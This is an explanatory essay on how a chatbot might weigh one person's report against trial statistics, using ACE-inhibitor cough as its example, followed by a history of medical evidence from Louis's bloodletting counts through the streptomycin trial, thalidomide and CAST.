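# Teaching AI systems when to weigh direct observation against aggregate statistical evidence

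## What one case and a population figure can each tell you

Evidence about what a medicine, machine or policy does comes in two broad forms. Direct observation is what someone has seen in the case at hand, or a first-hand report of it. Aggregate evidence is a figure that researchers compile from many cases, such as the rate of a side effect in a clinical trial. The two often conflict, and anyone acting on them must decide how much weight to give each.

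Language models now also have to weigh single cases against population figures. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Both kinds of evidence appear in its training text, which includes patients' forum posts as well as meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many trials). They also appear in documents the model retrieves while answering, in users' messages, and in the output of its own tools, as when it runs a program three times and the program crashes each time.

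Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a new blood-pressure tablet gave them a dry cough, and that it did the same to their mother and brother. The chatbot has data from a trial in which 10% of patients who took the drug developed a cough. The user says that figure must be far too low.

The chatbot could be answering any of three questions: how common the cough is among people who take the drug, whether the drug caused it in this user, and what this user should expect next from the same tablet or a similar one. The trial figure nearly settles the first question but is only indirect evidence on the second. On the third, it may be weaker evidence than a single past cough by this user.

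### How common the cough is

The drug in the example resembles the angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors, a real and very widely used group of drugs. *Adverse Effects of Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors in Humans* (Na Takuathung, Sakuludomkan and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that randomly assigned patients to an ACE inhibitor or a placebo (an inactive tablet). In the 99 trials that recorded cough, it appeared in 4,352 of 54,518 patients on an ACE inhibitor (8.0%) and 2,112 of 53,220 on placebo (4.0%). Adding the user's family to the treated patients raises that group's cough rate from 7.98% to 7.99%.

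People cough for many reasons, and about half of the coughs in the treated group would probably have occurred without the drug. Na Takuathung and colleagues put the excess over placebo at 3.7 percentage points, or one extra cough for roughly every 28 patients treated. A side-effect rate without a placebo comparison can show that ten percent of patients on the drug cough, but not that the drug makes ten percent of patients cough.

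Aggregate figures also have limits. *Angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor-induced cough* (2006), a clinical guideline, gives reported rates of cough ranging from 5 to 35%. The trials in the 2022 analysis had a median follow-up of 12 weeks, and trials tend to leave out patients at high risk of harm. Across 12 trials, angioedema, a rare and sometimes fatal swelling, was not clearly more frequent on ACE inhibitors than on placebo. The risk ratio (the rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.95. Na Takuathung and colleagues still tell doctors to watch for angioedema, partly because more than half of the cases may appear after a year or more of treatment. One patient's report can therefore describe a late, rare reaction that a short trial had little chance of recording.

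### Whether the drug caused it here

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain why a trial gives a clear answer about the future but only a partial one about the past. In their example, Ann has a headache, and in a large trial 30% of patients recovered with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann is deciding whether to take an aspirin, she only needs to compare those two rates. If she has already taken one and her headache has gone, she knows what happened but not whether she would have recovered anyway, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the aspirin.

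The trial still limits what the answer can be. Suppose x is the share of people who recover with aspirin and would not have recovered without it. The trial fixes the totals below but does not determine x.

| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers with aspirin | x | 0.30 − x | 0.30 |
| Does not recover with aspirin | 0.88 − x | x − 0.18 | 0.70 |
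| Total | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so x, the share of people who would recover only with aspirin, lies between 0.18 and 0.30. Ann is one of the 30% who recover with aspirin, so the probability that aspirin cured her is x divided by 0.30, which is between 60% and 100%. In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio (30/12, or 2.5, here). If aspirin never prevents a recovery, x is 0.18 and the probability is exactly 60%.

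The formula gives the user a fairly strong case when applied to the ACE-inhibitor data. The raw totals above give a risk ratio of about 2, and so a lower limit of 50%. Na Takuathung and colleagues, who weight the trials rather than simply adding up patients, get a ratio of 2.66 and a limit of 62%. *Angiotensin‐converting enzyme inhibitor induced cough compared with placebo, and other antihypertensives* (2023), an analysis of 135 trials, gives 2.21 and a limit of 55%. How rare a side effect is has little to do with whether the drug caused it in a patient who has it, so a chatbot would be wrong to reason that "only 10% of patients get this cough, so yours probably has another cause." If a reaction occurs in one patient in ten thousand, but is fifty times as common on the drug as off it, the drug is at least 98% likely to be the cause in a patient who has it.

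Lawyers often argue that a risk ratio above 2 proves causation "on the balance of probabilities". Dawid and colleagues accept this under their assumptions but reject the converse, because the probability of causation can still be above or below one half when the ratio is below 2.

But the assumptions are demanding. Ann must resemble the trial patients in everything that the person judging her case knows about her. Ann knows how bad her headache is. An onlooker doesn't, but may infer from her taking aspirin that it was bad, which would make recovery less likely with or without the drug. A chatbot is always an onlooker, though more data can help it. Dawid and colleagues give a case in which combining the trial data with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take aspirin raises the lower limit to 100%. In the trial, 12% of people recover untreated. In the records, people who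 skipped the aspirin and recovered already make up 12% of everyone. They account for everyone who would recover untreated, so none of the aspirin takers who recovered would have done so without it.

What happens to the patient afterwards can narrow the range as well, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. In its odds form the rule is:

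posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The starting probability that the tablet is to blame, 60%, comes from the trials and equals odds of 1.5 to 1. The user stops taking the tablet and the cough clears. According to *Angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor-induced cough*, a drug cough typically clears within one to four weeks of stopping, though it can linger for three months. If, for illustration, 80% of drug coughs and 40% of other coughs clear within a month, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 3 to 1. The user then restarts the tablet and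 the cough comes back. If that happens with 70% of drug coughs and 10% of others, the ratio is 7, the odds rise to 21 to 1 and the probability passes 95%. The trials supplied only the starting point, but the calculation can't be done without one. Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for giving too little weight to how common something is in a group when judging an individual case.

### What to expect next

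A forecast has to blend the two kinds of evidence. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, describe the extremes. A doctor who has never seen how a patient responds should use the average from everyone else. After a very long series of tests on that one patient, other people's results hardly matter. In between, some weighted average may do better than either. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a cough it takes a simple form:

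estimate = (w·p + k) / (w + n)

Here p is the population rate, n is the number of personal observations, k is how many of them were positive, and w is the number of observations the population rate counts as. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for an ideal observer in measuring how much weight language models give to evidence.

With p = 0.10, w = 20 and three coughs out of three, the estimate is (2 + 3)/23, or about 22%. With w = 200 it is (20 + 3)/203, or about 11%. So the three cases roughly double the forecast for the next relative who takes the tablet when w is 20, but barely change it when w is 200. The family's own record gets a share of n/(w + n) in the estimate, which is 13% when w is 20 and 1.5% when w is 200. Insurers set premiums the same way. If one shoe factory has had 3.1 accidents per million dollars of payroll and the industry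 has had 7.4, an actuary who gives the factory's own record a share of 30% will forecast 6.1.

The value of w depends on how much people differ, or in this example, how much families differ. If every family had nearly the same 10% risk, three coughs would be bad luck and would reveal little about a fourth relative. If some families are prone and others nearly immune, the same three coughs suggest that this family is prone. The usual model behind the formula assumes that family risks follow a beta distribution. In that model, w = 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around the average, and w = 200 to about 2 points.

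A bigger trial makes p more precise, but it doesn't necessarily justify a bigger w. If people were identical, w could grow about as large as the trial, but when they differ, it levels off at a value that depends on those differences, however many patients enrol. A trial that treats each patient once can't show what that value is. A cough rate of 10% could mean that everyone has a one-in-ten chance of coughing on each course of treatment, or that one person in ten coughs every time and the rest never do. A past cough predicts nothing about the next course in the first case, but in the second it means the patient will certainly cough again.

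Distinguishing these possibilities requires treating the same people repeatedly. In an n-of-1 trial, a doctor switches one patient between treatments in random order over several periods. Araujo and colleagues point out that a set of such trials can separate lasting differences in response from other variation. The design mostly needs a stable condition and an effect that reverses when treatment stops, a limit that *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026) stresses. This makes the design much more suitable for studying treatments for a cough than for a stroke.

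The evidence suggests a very small w for the user's own next dose. *Angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor-induced cough* reports that only a minority of patients who restart an ACE inhibitor remain free of the cough. With p at 10% and a single earlier cough, the chance of recurrence is above one half only if w is below 1.25. Data from fifty thousand other people then count for about as much as one observation of the patient. Doctors had already blamed the drug for the cough in the patients who restarted, so a doubtful first cough should count for less. *An evaluation of risk factors for adverse drug events* (2004) also supports a small w. It followed the records of 2,225 outpatients on ACE inhibitors and found that those with a history of cough on another drug of this type had 12.9 times the hazard of cough, meaning its rate over time.

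### How much three reports are worth

The formula assumes each observation is a random draw, but the user's three coughs probably aren't, since the user wrote because of them. If ten relatives took the tablet and the message mentions only the three who coughed, then n is 10, and with w = 20 the estimate drops from 22% to 17%.

Selection across users biases the evidence more. If every patient had the same independent 10% risk of a cough, all three members would cough in one of every thousand three-person families, or a thousand families in a million. Those are the families with a reason to write to a chatbot, post on a forum, or interest a doctor in publishing a case report (a written account of one patient or event). Families who took their tablets without incident have no such reason, so the written text a model learns from will contain far more reports of coughs than of uneventful prescriptions.

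Relatives are also not independent observations. They live together, catch the same colds and talk to each other, and once the mother has blamed the tablet, her son will listen for a cough. A common correction for this divides the number of reports, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.5, three reports carry as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the estimate with w = 20 falls to about 16%.

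Shared genes are another complication. *Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme (ACE) Gene Insertion/Deletion Polymorphism and ACE Inhibitor-Related Cough* links the cough to a variant of the ACE gene, with pooled odds ratios of 1.37 or 1.61 depending on the statistical model. An association of that size is too small to explain why a whole family coughs. But to the extent that relatives do share a susceptibility, their coughs are a better guide to what the next relative can expect than strangers' coughs would be, and weaker evidence of how common the effect is among the public.

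### Recovery after a treatment

The user might instead have reported that a two-week cough went away after they took a herbal syrup. This is weak evidence that the syrup works, because most coughs go away anyway. If 90% of coughs clear within a month with a syrup that works and 80% clear with one that does nothing, a recovery multiplies the odds that the syrup works by only 1.125. A recovery is much stronger evidence when hardly anyone recovers untreated. Araujo and colleagues mention Pasteur's rabies vaccine and early penicillin as treatments that doctors accepted as effective after very few successes.

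Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, measured how much patients improve without treatment. They used 37 trials, with 2,900 patients, that compared no treatment, placebo and an active treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. By these figures, 24% of the treated patients' improvement was spontaneous and another 20% was an effect of placebo, leaving a little over half for the treatment itself. The spontaneous share ranged from 45% for nausea to essentially none for insomnia. Most of the treatments were psychological or physical, such as hypnosis and acupuncture, and untreated patients knew they were receiving nothing. Krogsbøll and colleagues suspect that bias accounts for some of the apparent benefit, so the treatment's true share may be smaller.

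Part of the spontaneous improvement is regression to the mean. Symptoms fluctuate, and people usually seek care when theirs are worse than average, as *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* explains, so their symptoms will tend to be milder at the next measurement whatever they take. The size of the shift depends on how well one measurement predicts another. Suppose systolic blood pressure averages 130 in a population and two readings from the same person correlate at 0.6. People with a first reading of 160 will then average 130 + 0.6 × 30, or 148, at the next visit without any treatment. The idea goes back to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for a real effect.

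Krogsbøll and colleagues saw the opposite in four blood-pressure trials, which they set aside. Three of these had observed patients for four to eight weeks before assigning treatments, by which time regression to the mean had already happened, and the readings barely moved afterwards. *Not just spontaneous remission* (2026) also raises the possibility that patients overstate their symptoms at a first screening to get help, which would make later scores look like improvement. Untreated patients in a randomized trial go through most of this too, so subtracting their improvement removes much of it, while collecting more reports from satisfied patients does not. The same concern is why the clearing of the user's cough got a likelihood ratio of only 2 earlier, while its return when they restarted the tablet got 7.

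### Which population

So far p has been a single number, but the user belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. The group whose statistics are applied to an individual is called the reference class, and the problem of choosing it is the reference class problem. In 1876 the English logician John Venn illustrated it with the example of estimating the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. The estimate differs depending on whether one uses the statistics for Englishmen, fifty-year-old men, or people with tuberculosis.

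For ACE inhibitors, the choice of class matters a good deal. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of ethnic differences in risk*, McDowell and colleagues (2006) found that the cough was 2.7 times as likely in East Asian as in white patients (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *An evaluation of risk factors for adverse drug events* reports a hazard ratio of 2.5 both for East Asian patients and for people with a history of smoking. The drug may matter too. Na Takuathung and colleagues calculated a risk ratio of 4.19 for perindopril and 1.23 for enalapril. But *Angiotensin‐converting enzyme inhibitor induced cough compared with placebo, and other antihypertensives* ranks the drugs and then concludes that they all carry a similar risk, so it is unclear whether "people on enalapril" is a better class than "people on any ACE inhibitor".

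Narrowing the class as far as possible doesn't solve the problem. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) returns to Ann and her aspirin and considers using every participant in the trial, or only those who match her on every available characteristic. It treats neither choice as safe and proposes a statistical procedure for selecting which characteristics to use. Using the whole trial can hide the effect of a trait that strongly influences how Ann responds, while requiring an exact match may leave too few people to calculate a rate.

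The choice of class also changes w. Members of a narrower class resemble one another more, so their average deserves more weight against a personal observation, but only to the extent that the class still has enough patients to give a reliable average. Some of the personal evidence may also have been used to choose the class. If the chatbot looks up the rate for people who have coughed on an ACE inhibitor before, it has used the user's cough to choose p, and including that cough in k would count it twice.

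## 1828 to 1991: Bedside observation and counted patients in medicine

Doctors have disagreed for nearly two centuries about how much statistics from other patients should guide the treatment of the one in front of them. The dispute became public in Paris in the 1830s, over bloodletting and bladder stones. Twentieth-century medicine settled much of it in favour of statistics, but in 1961 doctors correctly linked thalidomide to birth defects from a small number of cases, before anyone had run a trial.

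### Bloodletting and the numerical method

In the early nineteenth century the Paris doctor François Broussais taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ, and he treated fevers by putting leeches on the skin near that organ. France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833, according to the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia's *The bloodletting controversy* in the James Lind Library.

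Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, who had spent years writing up cases and performing autopsies in Paris hospitals, doubted Broussais's theory. In an article of 1828 and a book of 1835, he analysed 77 previously healthy patients with pneumonia. Doctors had bled every one of them, so Louis could only compare early bleeding with late bleeding.

| | First bled on days 1 to 4 | First bled on days 5 to 9 |
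|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| Average length of illness | 3 days shorter | 3 days longer |

Louis called the difference in deaths "startling and apparently absurd". Morabia's earlier reanalysis, *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996), found that early bleeding was associated with a shorter illness among survivors but may have increased the number of deaths. A doctor who judged the treatment only by the survivors would have noticed their quick recoveries and concluded that early bleeding worked.

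The comparison has several weaknesses, and Louis saw some of them. The group bled at the start of the illness had nearly twice as many patients over fifty as the group bled later, which he thought must have greatly affected mortality. He also worried that the patients bled late had already come through the worst of the disease. He compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference, but that doesn't remove the problem. Everyone in the late group had survived at least four days before treatment began, so a patient who died on day three could only appear in the early group.

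The groups were small, too. Morabia gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about seven times in a hundred if the timing of the bleeding had no effect. He concludes that early bleeding is highly unlikely to have protected patients. That may be a little strong, since the age difference and the late group's head start both make early bleeding look worse than it was.

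Louis concluded cautiously that bleeding had some use within narrow limits, and he recommended reserving it for severe cases. He also preferred the lancet to leeches but gave no figures to support this preference. The book's effect on practice is hard to assess, because Broussais's ideas were already losing support when it came out.

The method outlasted the result. *The Lancet* explained it to British doctors in 1835, in a passage quoted by the medical historian Tröhler (2020). In its example, 25 in 100 pneumonia patients die without treatment, and the illness lasts 21 days on average. To test a treatment against these figures, a doctor needs only to give it to a considerable number of similar patients, count the deaths and average the durations. Most of the argument over the next century was about how anyone could know that the patients were similar.

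### The Paris debates

Jean Civiale, a Paris surgeon, had developed an instrument that passed up the urethra and crushed bladder stones, an operation called lithotripsy. The usual alternative was lithotomy, in which the surgeon cut into the bladder without anaesthetic and removed the stone. To show that crushing was safer, Civiale collected results from leading surgeons across Europe. The Paris Academy of Sciences asked four of its members to assess his work. Their 1835 report, translated as *Statistical research on conditions caused by calculi* (2001), gives 1,141 deaths in 5,715 lithotomies (20%) and 6 deaths among 257 lithotripsy patients (2.3%).

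More than half of the lithotomy patients were under 14, an age at which recovery was much more likely, but only two or three of the lithotripsy patients were. This difference favoured lithotomy, so adjusting for age widens the gap in death rates. If children died half as often as adults, the adult death rate from lithotomy would have been about 27%.

The choice of patients probably had the opposite effect. The report says that crushing was dangerous, difficult or impossible for a fairly large number of patients, who needed lithotomy instead. Civiale's practice in 1860 and 1861 suggests how much this selection could matter. *Poisson, Lithotomy vs Lithotrity Surgery Mortality Rates*, a collection of notes on his data, records 3 deaths among 88 patients whose stones he crushed and 7 among 17 patients he cut. His death rate for lithotomy was 41%, twice the European figure, presumably because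 he cut only the patients he couldn't treat any other way.

François Double, the doctor who wrote the academy's report, extended his argument beyond bladder stones. He argued that statistics requires the investigator to lose sight of the patient as an individual and treat him "only as a fraction of the species", whereas a doctor always has to treat one man with all his peculiarities. No one can use mortality tables to predict when Pierre will die, or the ratio of boys to girls at birth to predict the sex of a particular unborn child.

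Double also argued that a group rate is a valid basis for a prediction only for someone who knows nothing else about the case, and a doctor at the bedside always knows something else. He added that the published cases were a poor sample of medicine, because for every few hundred reported by a few prolific writers, thousands more were lost in the practices of doctors who had no time to write. The season, the crowding of the hospital, the surgeon's skill and the patient's constitution also affected the outcome. He cited the anatomist Giovanni Battista Morgagni, who had said that observations should be weighed and not counted.

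Much of this was reasonable. Nick Black, a health services researcher who wrote a commentary on the translation, thinks the academy was right in 1835 to distrust crude comparisons of selected patients. In its report, the academy also praised the new operation, asked Civiale for more data and detail, and said the useful question was which patients should have which operation.

A similar debate followed at the Royal Academy of Medicine in 1837 about treatments for typhoid fever and pneumonia. Louis defended counting, and Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a doctor from Montpellier, attacked it over seven sessions. Tröhler (2020) describes the attack without much sympathy in *The French road to Gavarret’s clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*. D'Amador wanted doctors to reason from the similarities between cases, and he feared that counting would turn medicine into a lottery. He also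 asked what would happen to the minority if doctors gave everyone the treatment that suited the majority.

The answer to the question about the minority depends on whether doctors can recognise in advance which patients will do badly. If they can, they should count those patients separately, and the average for everyone is the wrong figure to use. If they can't, a patient who refuses the treatment with the better average is only accepting worse odds. Double's point about the doctor's extra knowledge has a similar answer. Knowing more about Pierre is a reason to look for a narrower group of people like him, but the doctor still needs to know what happened to those people.

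Louis replied in *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* that every other method also faces the difficulty of finding similar cases. A doctor who relies on experience also reasons from past patients, but from memory and without a record of the total. Louis also claimed that errors would cancel out when both groups were large. Morabia points out that this would have been a safe assumption about errors from patient selection only if chance had decided which group each patient went into, but surgeons had decided this in Civiale's data.

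Jules Gavarret, a doctor who had studied under the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, dealt with the question of numbers in a textbook of 1840. He argued that a difference between two treatments should count only if it exceeds a limit, and that the limit shrinks as the number of patients grows. He asked for a probability of 212 in 213 that the difference was not due to chance, and for at least 200 patients in each group, preferably 300. His calculation differed from a modern confidence interval, but a rough modern equivalent of the limit is

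limit = 2.83 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. For Louis's pneumonia patients the limit comes to about 30 percentage points. The difference he found was 19, so by this standard he should have ignored it. For Civiale's operations the limit is about 3 points and the difference was almost 18. Chance can't explain Civiale's result, but the formula is no help with the possibility that his lithotripsy patients had the easier stones.

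Few doctors outside Germany took much notice of Gavarret. Hospitals collected more and more statistics, often with nothing to compare them with. In 1859 the medical academy in Paris debated tracheotomy, an operation to open the windpipe. The academy had figures showing that 27% of 446 operations at a children's hospital had succeeded, but no agreed figure for how many of those children would have lived without surgery. Tröhler reports that doctors of the period mostly relied on case descriptions or asked whether a treatment "made sense".

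### Streptomycin and allocation by chance

In the 1940s tuberculosis was the leading cause of death among young adults in Europe and North America. Streptomycin, a new antibiotic, had killed the bacteria in test tubes and worked in guinea pigs. Britain had few dollars after the war and could buy only a limited amount. Britain's Medical Research Council had to decide how to test the drug.

The Medical Research Council made different decisions about streptomycin for different forms of tuberculosis. John Crofton, a doctor who worked on the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, explains why in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). Tuberculous meningitis and miliary tuberculosis, in which the infection spreads throughout the body, had killed almost every patient, so any recovery was convincing evidence that the drug worked. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs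 often recovered on their own, even from very advanced disease, so a recovery on streptomycin was weak evidence that the drug had helped.

For the lung disease, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that with so little streptomycin available, it would be unethical not to compare it with the standard treatment, bed rest. The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, rapidly worsening disease in both lungs. When the coordinating centre accepted a patient, staff opened the next in a numbered series of envelopes. The card inside assigned the patient either to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. Random numbers determined the order of the cards, and each hospital had separate series for men and women.

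The envelopes mattered as much as the random numbers because they kept doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who knew it would be bed rest alone might hold back someone who seemed especially ill, and the groups would differ before treatment began. *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948), the published report, became a landmark partly because it described the precautions against this in detail. Three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and the patients didn't know they were in a trial.

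After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%). Crofton counts 15 deaths among the 52 patients on bed rest alone (29%). The Clinical Times gives that group's death rate as 27%, which means 14 deaths.

On the lower count the difference is 20 percentage points, almost the same as the 19 points in Louis's data, and the groups were only slightly larger. Chance was a less likely explanation this time, with a probability below one in a hundred. But the bigger improvement was in how the groups were formed. In Louis's study, older patients and patients who died quickly tended to end up in one group rather than the other. In the streptomycin trial, age, constitution and everything else on Double's list could differ between the groups only by chance, and a formula like Gavarret's can be used to calculate how much chance to allow for. Hill therefore did not need identical patients,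 or even a complete list of their differences.

The trial also showed that an early benefit could fade quickly. At six months, laboratories could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients. In the following six months, 8 more patients died in the streptomycin group and 9 in the other group. Crofton saw his patients improve at first, but many then got worse as their bacteria became resistant. The council shortened the course of treatment from six months to four. Later trials found that combining streptomycin with a second drug, PAS, reduced resistance and was far more effective than either drug alone.

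Randomized trials became routine in tuberculosis research. One tested bed rest, which the 1948 trial had given to everybody, and found no evidence that it helped. Yet Crofton thought the harder intellectual work was finding out why treatment failed in particular patients, which meant studying the drug resistance of each patient's bacteria. His team in Edinburgh combined these studies with the trial results and eventually reported curing every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, though other doctors didn't believe the figures for years.

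### Thalidomide

Thalidomide came into use in 1956, first for influenza, then as a sedative and remedy for morning sickness. Doctors thought it was very safe. An encyclopedia entry that reprints the first warning, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, explains that they assumed the placenta would keep out any drug that didn't kill the mother, although some experiments had already contradicted this. An overdose of thalidomide wasn't fatal, so the drug seemed harmless to the child too. Manufacturers didn't test drugs for birth defects in pregnant animals.

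William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, noticed several babies with severe malformations whose mothers had taken the drug. He and a midwife, Pat Sparrow, made the connection, and in June 1961 he persuaded his hospital to stop prescribing it to pregnant women, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on*. His letter to *The Lancet*, McBride (1961), in *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, appeared that December and had only three paragraphs. About one in five of the women who took thalidomide in early pregnancy had had a severely malformed child, as Vandenbroucke (2003), in *Thalidomide*, summarises it. McBride put the usual rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5%. (The transcription by UNSW Embryology has 15%, apparently because of a lost decimal point.)

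Those two figures give a risk ratio (RR) of about 13. By the formula in the previous section, 1 − 1/RR, the drug was at least 92% likely to have caused an affected child's abnormalities. This understates the evidence, because the 1.5% covers abnormalities of every kind, while McBride saw a distinctive pattern in which the long bones of the limbs had failed to develop.

So few cases were sufficient because the malformation was rare. Suppose a limb defect affects one baby in 10,000, and an obstetrician sees it in three of fifteen babies whose mothers took a new drug. If the drug were harmless, the chance of this would be about one in two billion. If the defect affected one baby in ten, the chance of seeing at least three cases would be 18%, and many obstetricians would see a similar cluster. The three coughs in one family were weak evidence because coughs are common. Even if only the obstetrician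 with the most alarming cases writes to a journal, the world has too few obstetricians for chance to be a likely explanation of the limb defects.

Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, started with malformed babies and asked what their mothers had taken. Sydney University Press reports that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk, had taken a thalidomide preparation early in pregnancy. Lenz presented this finding in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961, four weeks before McBride's letter appeared. *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (Lenz, 1962), his own letter to *The Lancet*, reported that he had seen 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug.

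The figure of 41 out of 46 means little without an estimate of how many other mothers took thalidomide, but a very rough estimate is enough. The odds that an affected baby's mother had taken it were 41 to 5, or 8.2 to 1. If one in ten of all pregnant women had taken it, their odds were 1 to 9, and the odds ratio is 74. If half had taken it, which is surely far too many, the odds ratio is still 8.2. For a rare condition, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so Lenz could have badly misjudged how many women took the drug and still been right that it was dangerous.

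The timing of exposure supported the same conclusion. Later research showed that thalidomide caused harm only when taken during a certain stage of pregnancy, which explains why many women who took it had healthy children. Some mothers of affected babies couldn't remember taking it, which seemed to count against the theory until investigators found it in a flu remedy called Grippex. The differences between countries were even more striking. West Germany had thousands of affected children, while East Germany had none. Canada had more than 150, while the United States, where the drug had not gone on sale, had almost none.

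Thalidomide affected around 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 the United States tightened its drug laws, and in 1964 Britain set up a scheme for doctors to report suspected drug reactions. The British scheme rests on the assumption that harm from the next drug like thalidomide will probably also appear first as a few strange cases in a doctor's practice.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

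After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely than others to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and a doctor could confirm this for each patient by comparing heart recordings from before and after treatment. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first paper from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), acknowledged that no one knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths. An earlier pilot study of about 500 patients had been too small to settle the question.

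CAST began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987 and planned to randomize 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Every patient tried the drugs openly before randomization, and only those who responded went on to the main trial. The required suppression of extra beats was 80 to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*.

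Because of this trial period, every patient in the comparison, including those in the placebo group, already had recordings showing that a drug worked for them. Their doctors had about as good a reason to prescribe it to them as bedside observation could supply.

On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find 56 deaths among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. In the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

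Doctors had been right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and right that patients with extra beats died more often. But it doesn't follow that suppressing the beats saves lives. The beats might be a sign of a damaged heart and not the thing that kills the patient, in the way that yellow fingers are a sign of smoking and washing them does nothing for the lungs. A drug can also do other things to the heart that don't appear in a count of extra beats. Its effect on deaths has two parts:

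total effect = effect through the extra beats + effect through everything else the drug does

The heart recordings gave information about the first part at most. CAST measured the total, an increase of 4.8 percentage points in the death rate. If suppressing the beats saved one patient in a hundred, the drugs must have killed nearly six in a hundred in other ways. Researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

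The other routes are less clear. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that deaths from arrhythmia were 3.6 times as common on the drugs, so the most likely explanation is that drugs meant to steady the heart's rhythm sometimes made it fatally unstable. The trial's final paper, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), nevertheless described the mechanism as unknown.

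Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. A doctor with twenty such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and the death of someone who has recently had a heart attack doesn't look suspicious. Fainting, heart failure, angina and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either. An n-of-1 trial in one of these patients could have shown repeatedly that the extra beats went away, but such a trial can't be used to study death.

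CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not use encainide or flecainide for arrhythmias with mild or no symptoms after a heart attack, even when the drugs suppress the arrhythmias. The conclusion applies only to those patients, because someone with a dangerous arrhythmia has a much higher risk of dying untreated, and the balance of benefit and harm could differ.

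### When a few cases are enough

Thalidomide differed from the other episodes in how much observers could learn from a single case. Greater care does not explain the difference, since Louis was meticulous and the cardiologists had recordings. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a case is, here by comparing an effect of the size that the figures suggest with no effect.

| One observed case | With the treatment | Comparison | Likelihood ratio |
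|---|---|---|---|
| Severe malformation after thalidomide | 20% | 1.5% | 13 |
| Death on encainide or flecainide | 8.3% | 3.5% | 2.4 |
| Death after early bleeding | 44% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Six-month survival on streptomycin, lung disease | 93% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Survival on encainide or flecainide | 91.7% | 96.5% | 0.95 |

Ordinary successes are evidence too, not just the striking cases. A doctor who gave encainide to twelve patients and lost one would have seen almost exactly the trial's death rate, yet the one death and eleven survivals together multiply the odds that the drug is harmful by only about 1.4. An obstetrician who saw one malformed child and four healthy ones after thalidomide could multiply the odds that it was harmful by about 6, or by about 800 if the malformation normally affects one baby in 10,000.

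A few survivors were enough to show that streptomycin worked in meningitis, because nearly everyone with the disease had died before. They were not enough in lung disease, although the drug and often the doctors were the same. Later rankings of medical evidence favored trials but made an exception for dramatic effects like the one in meningitis.

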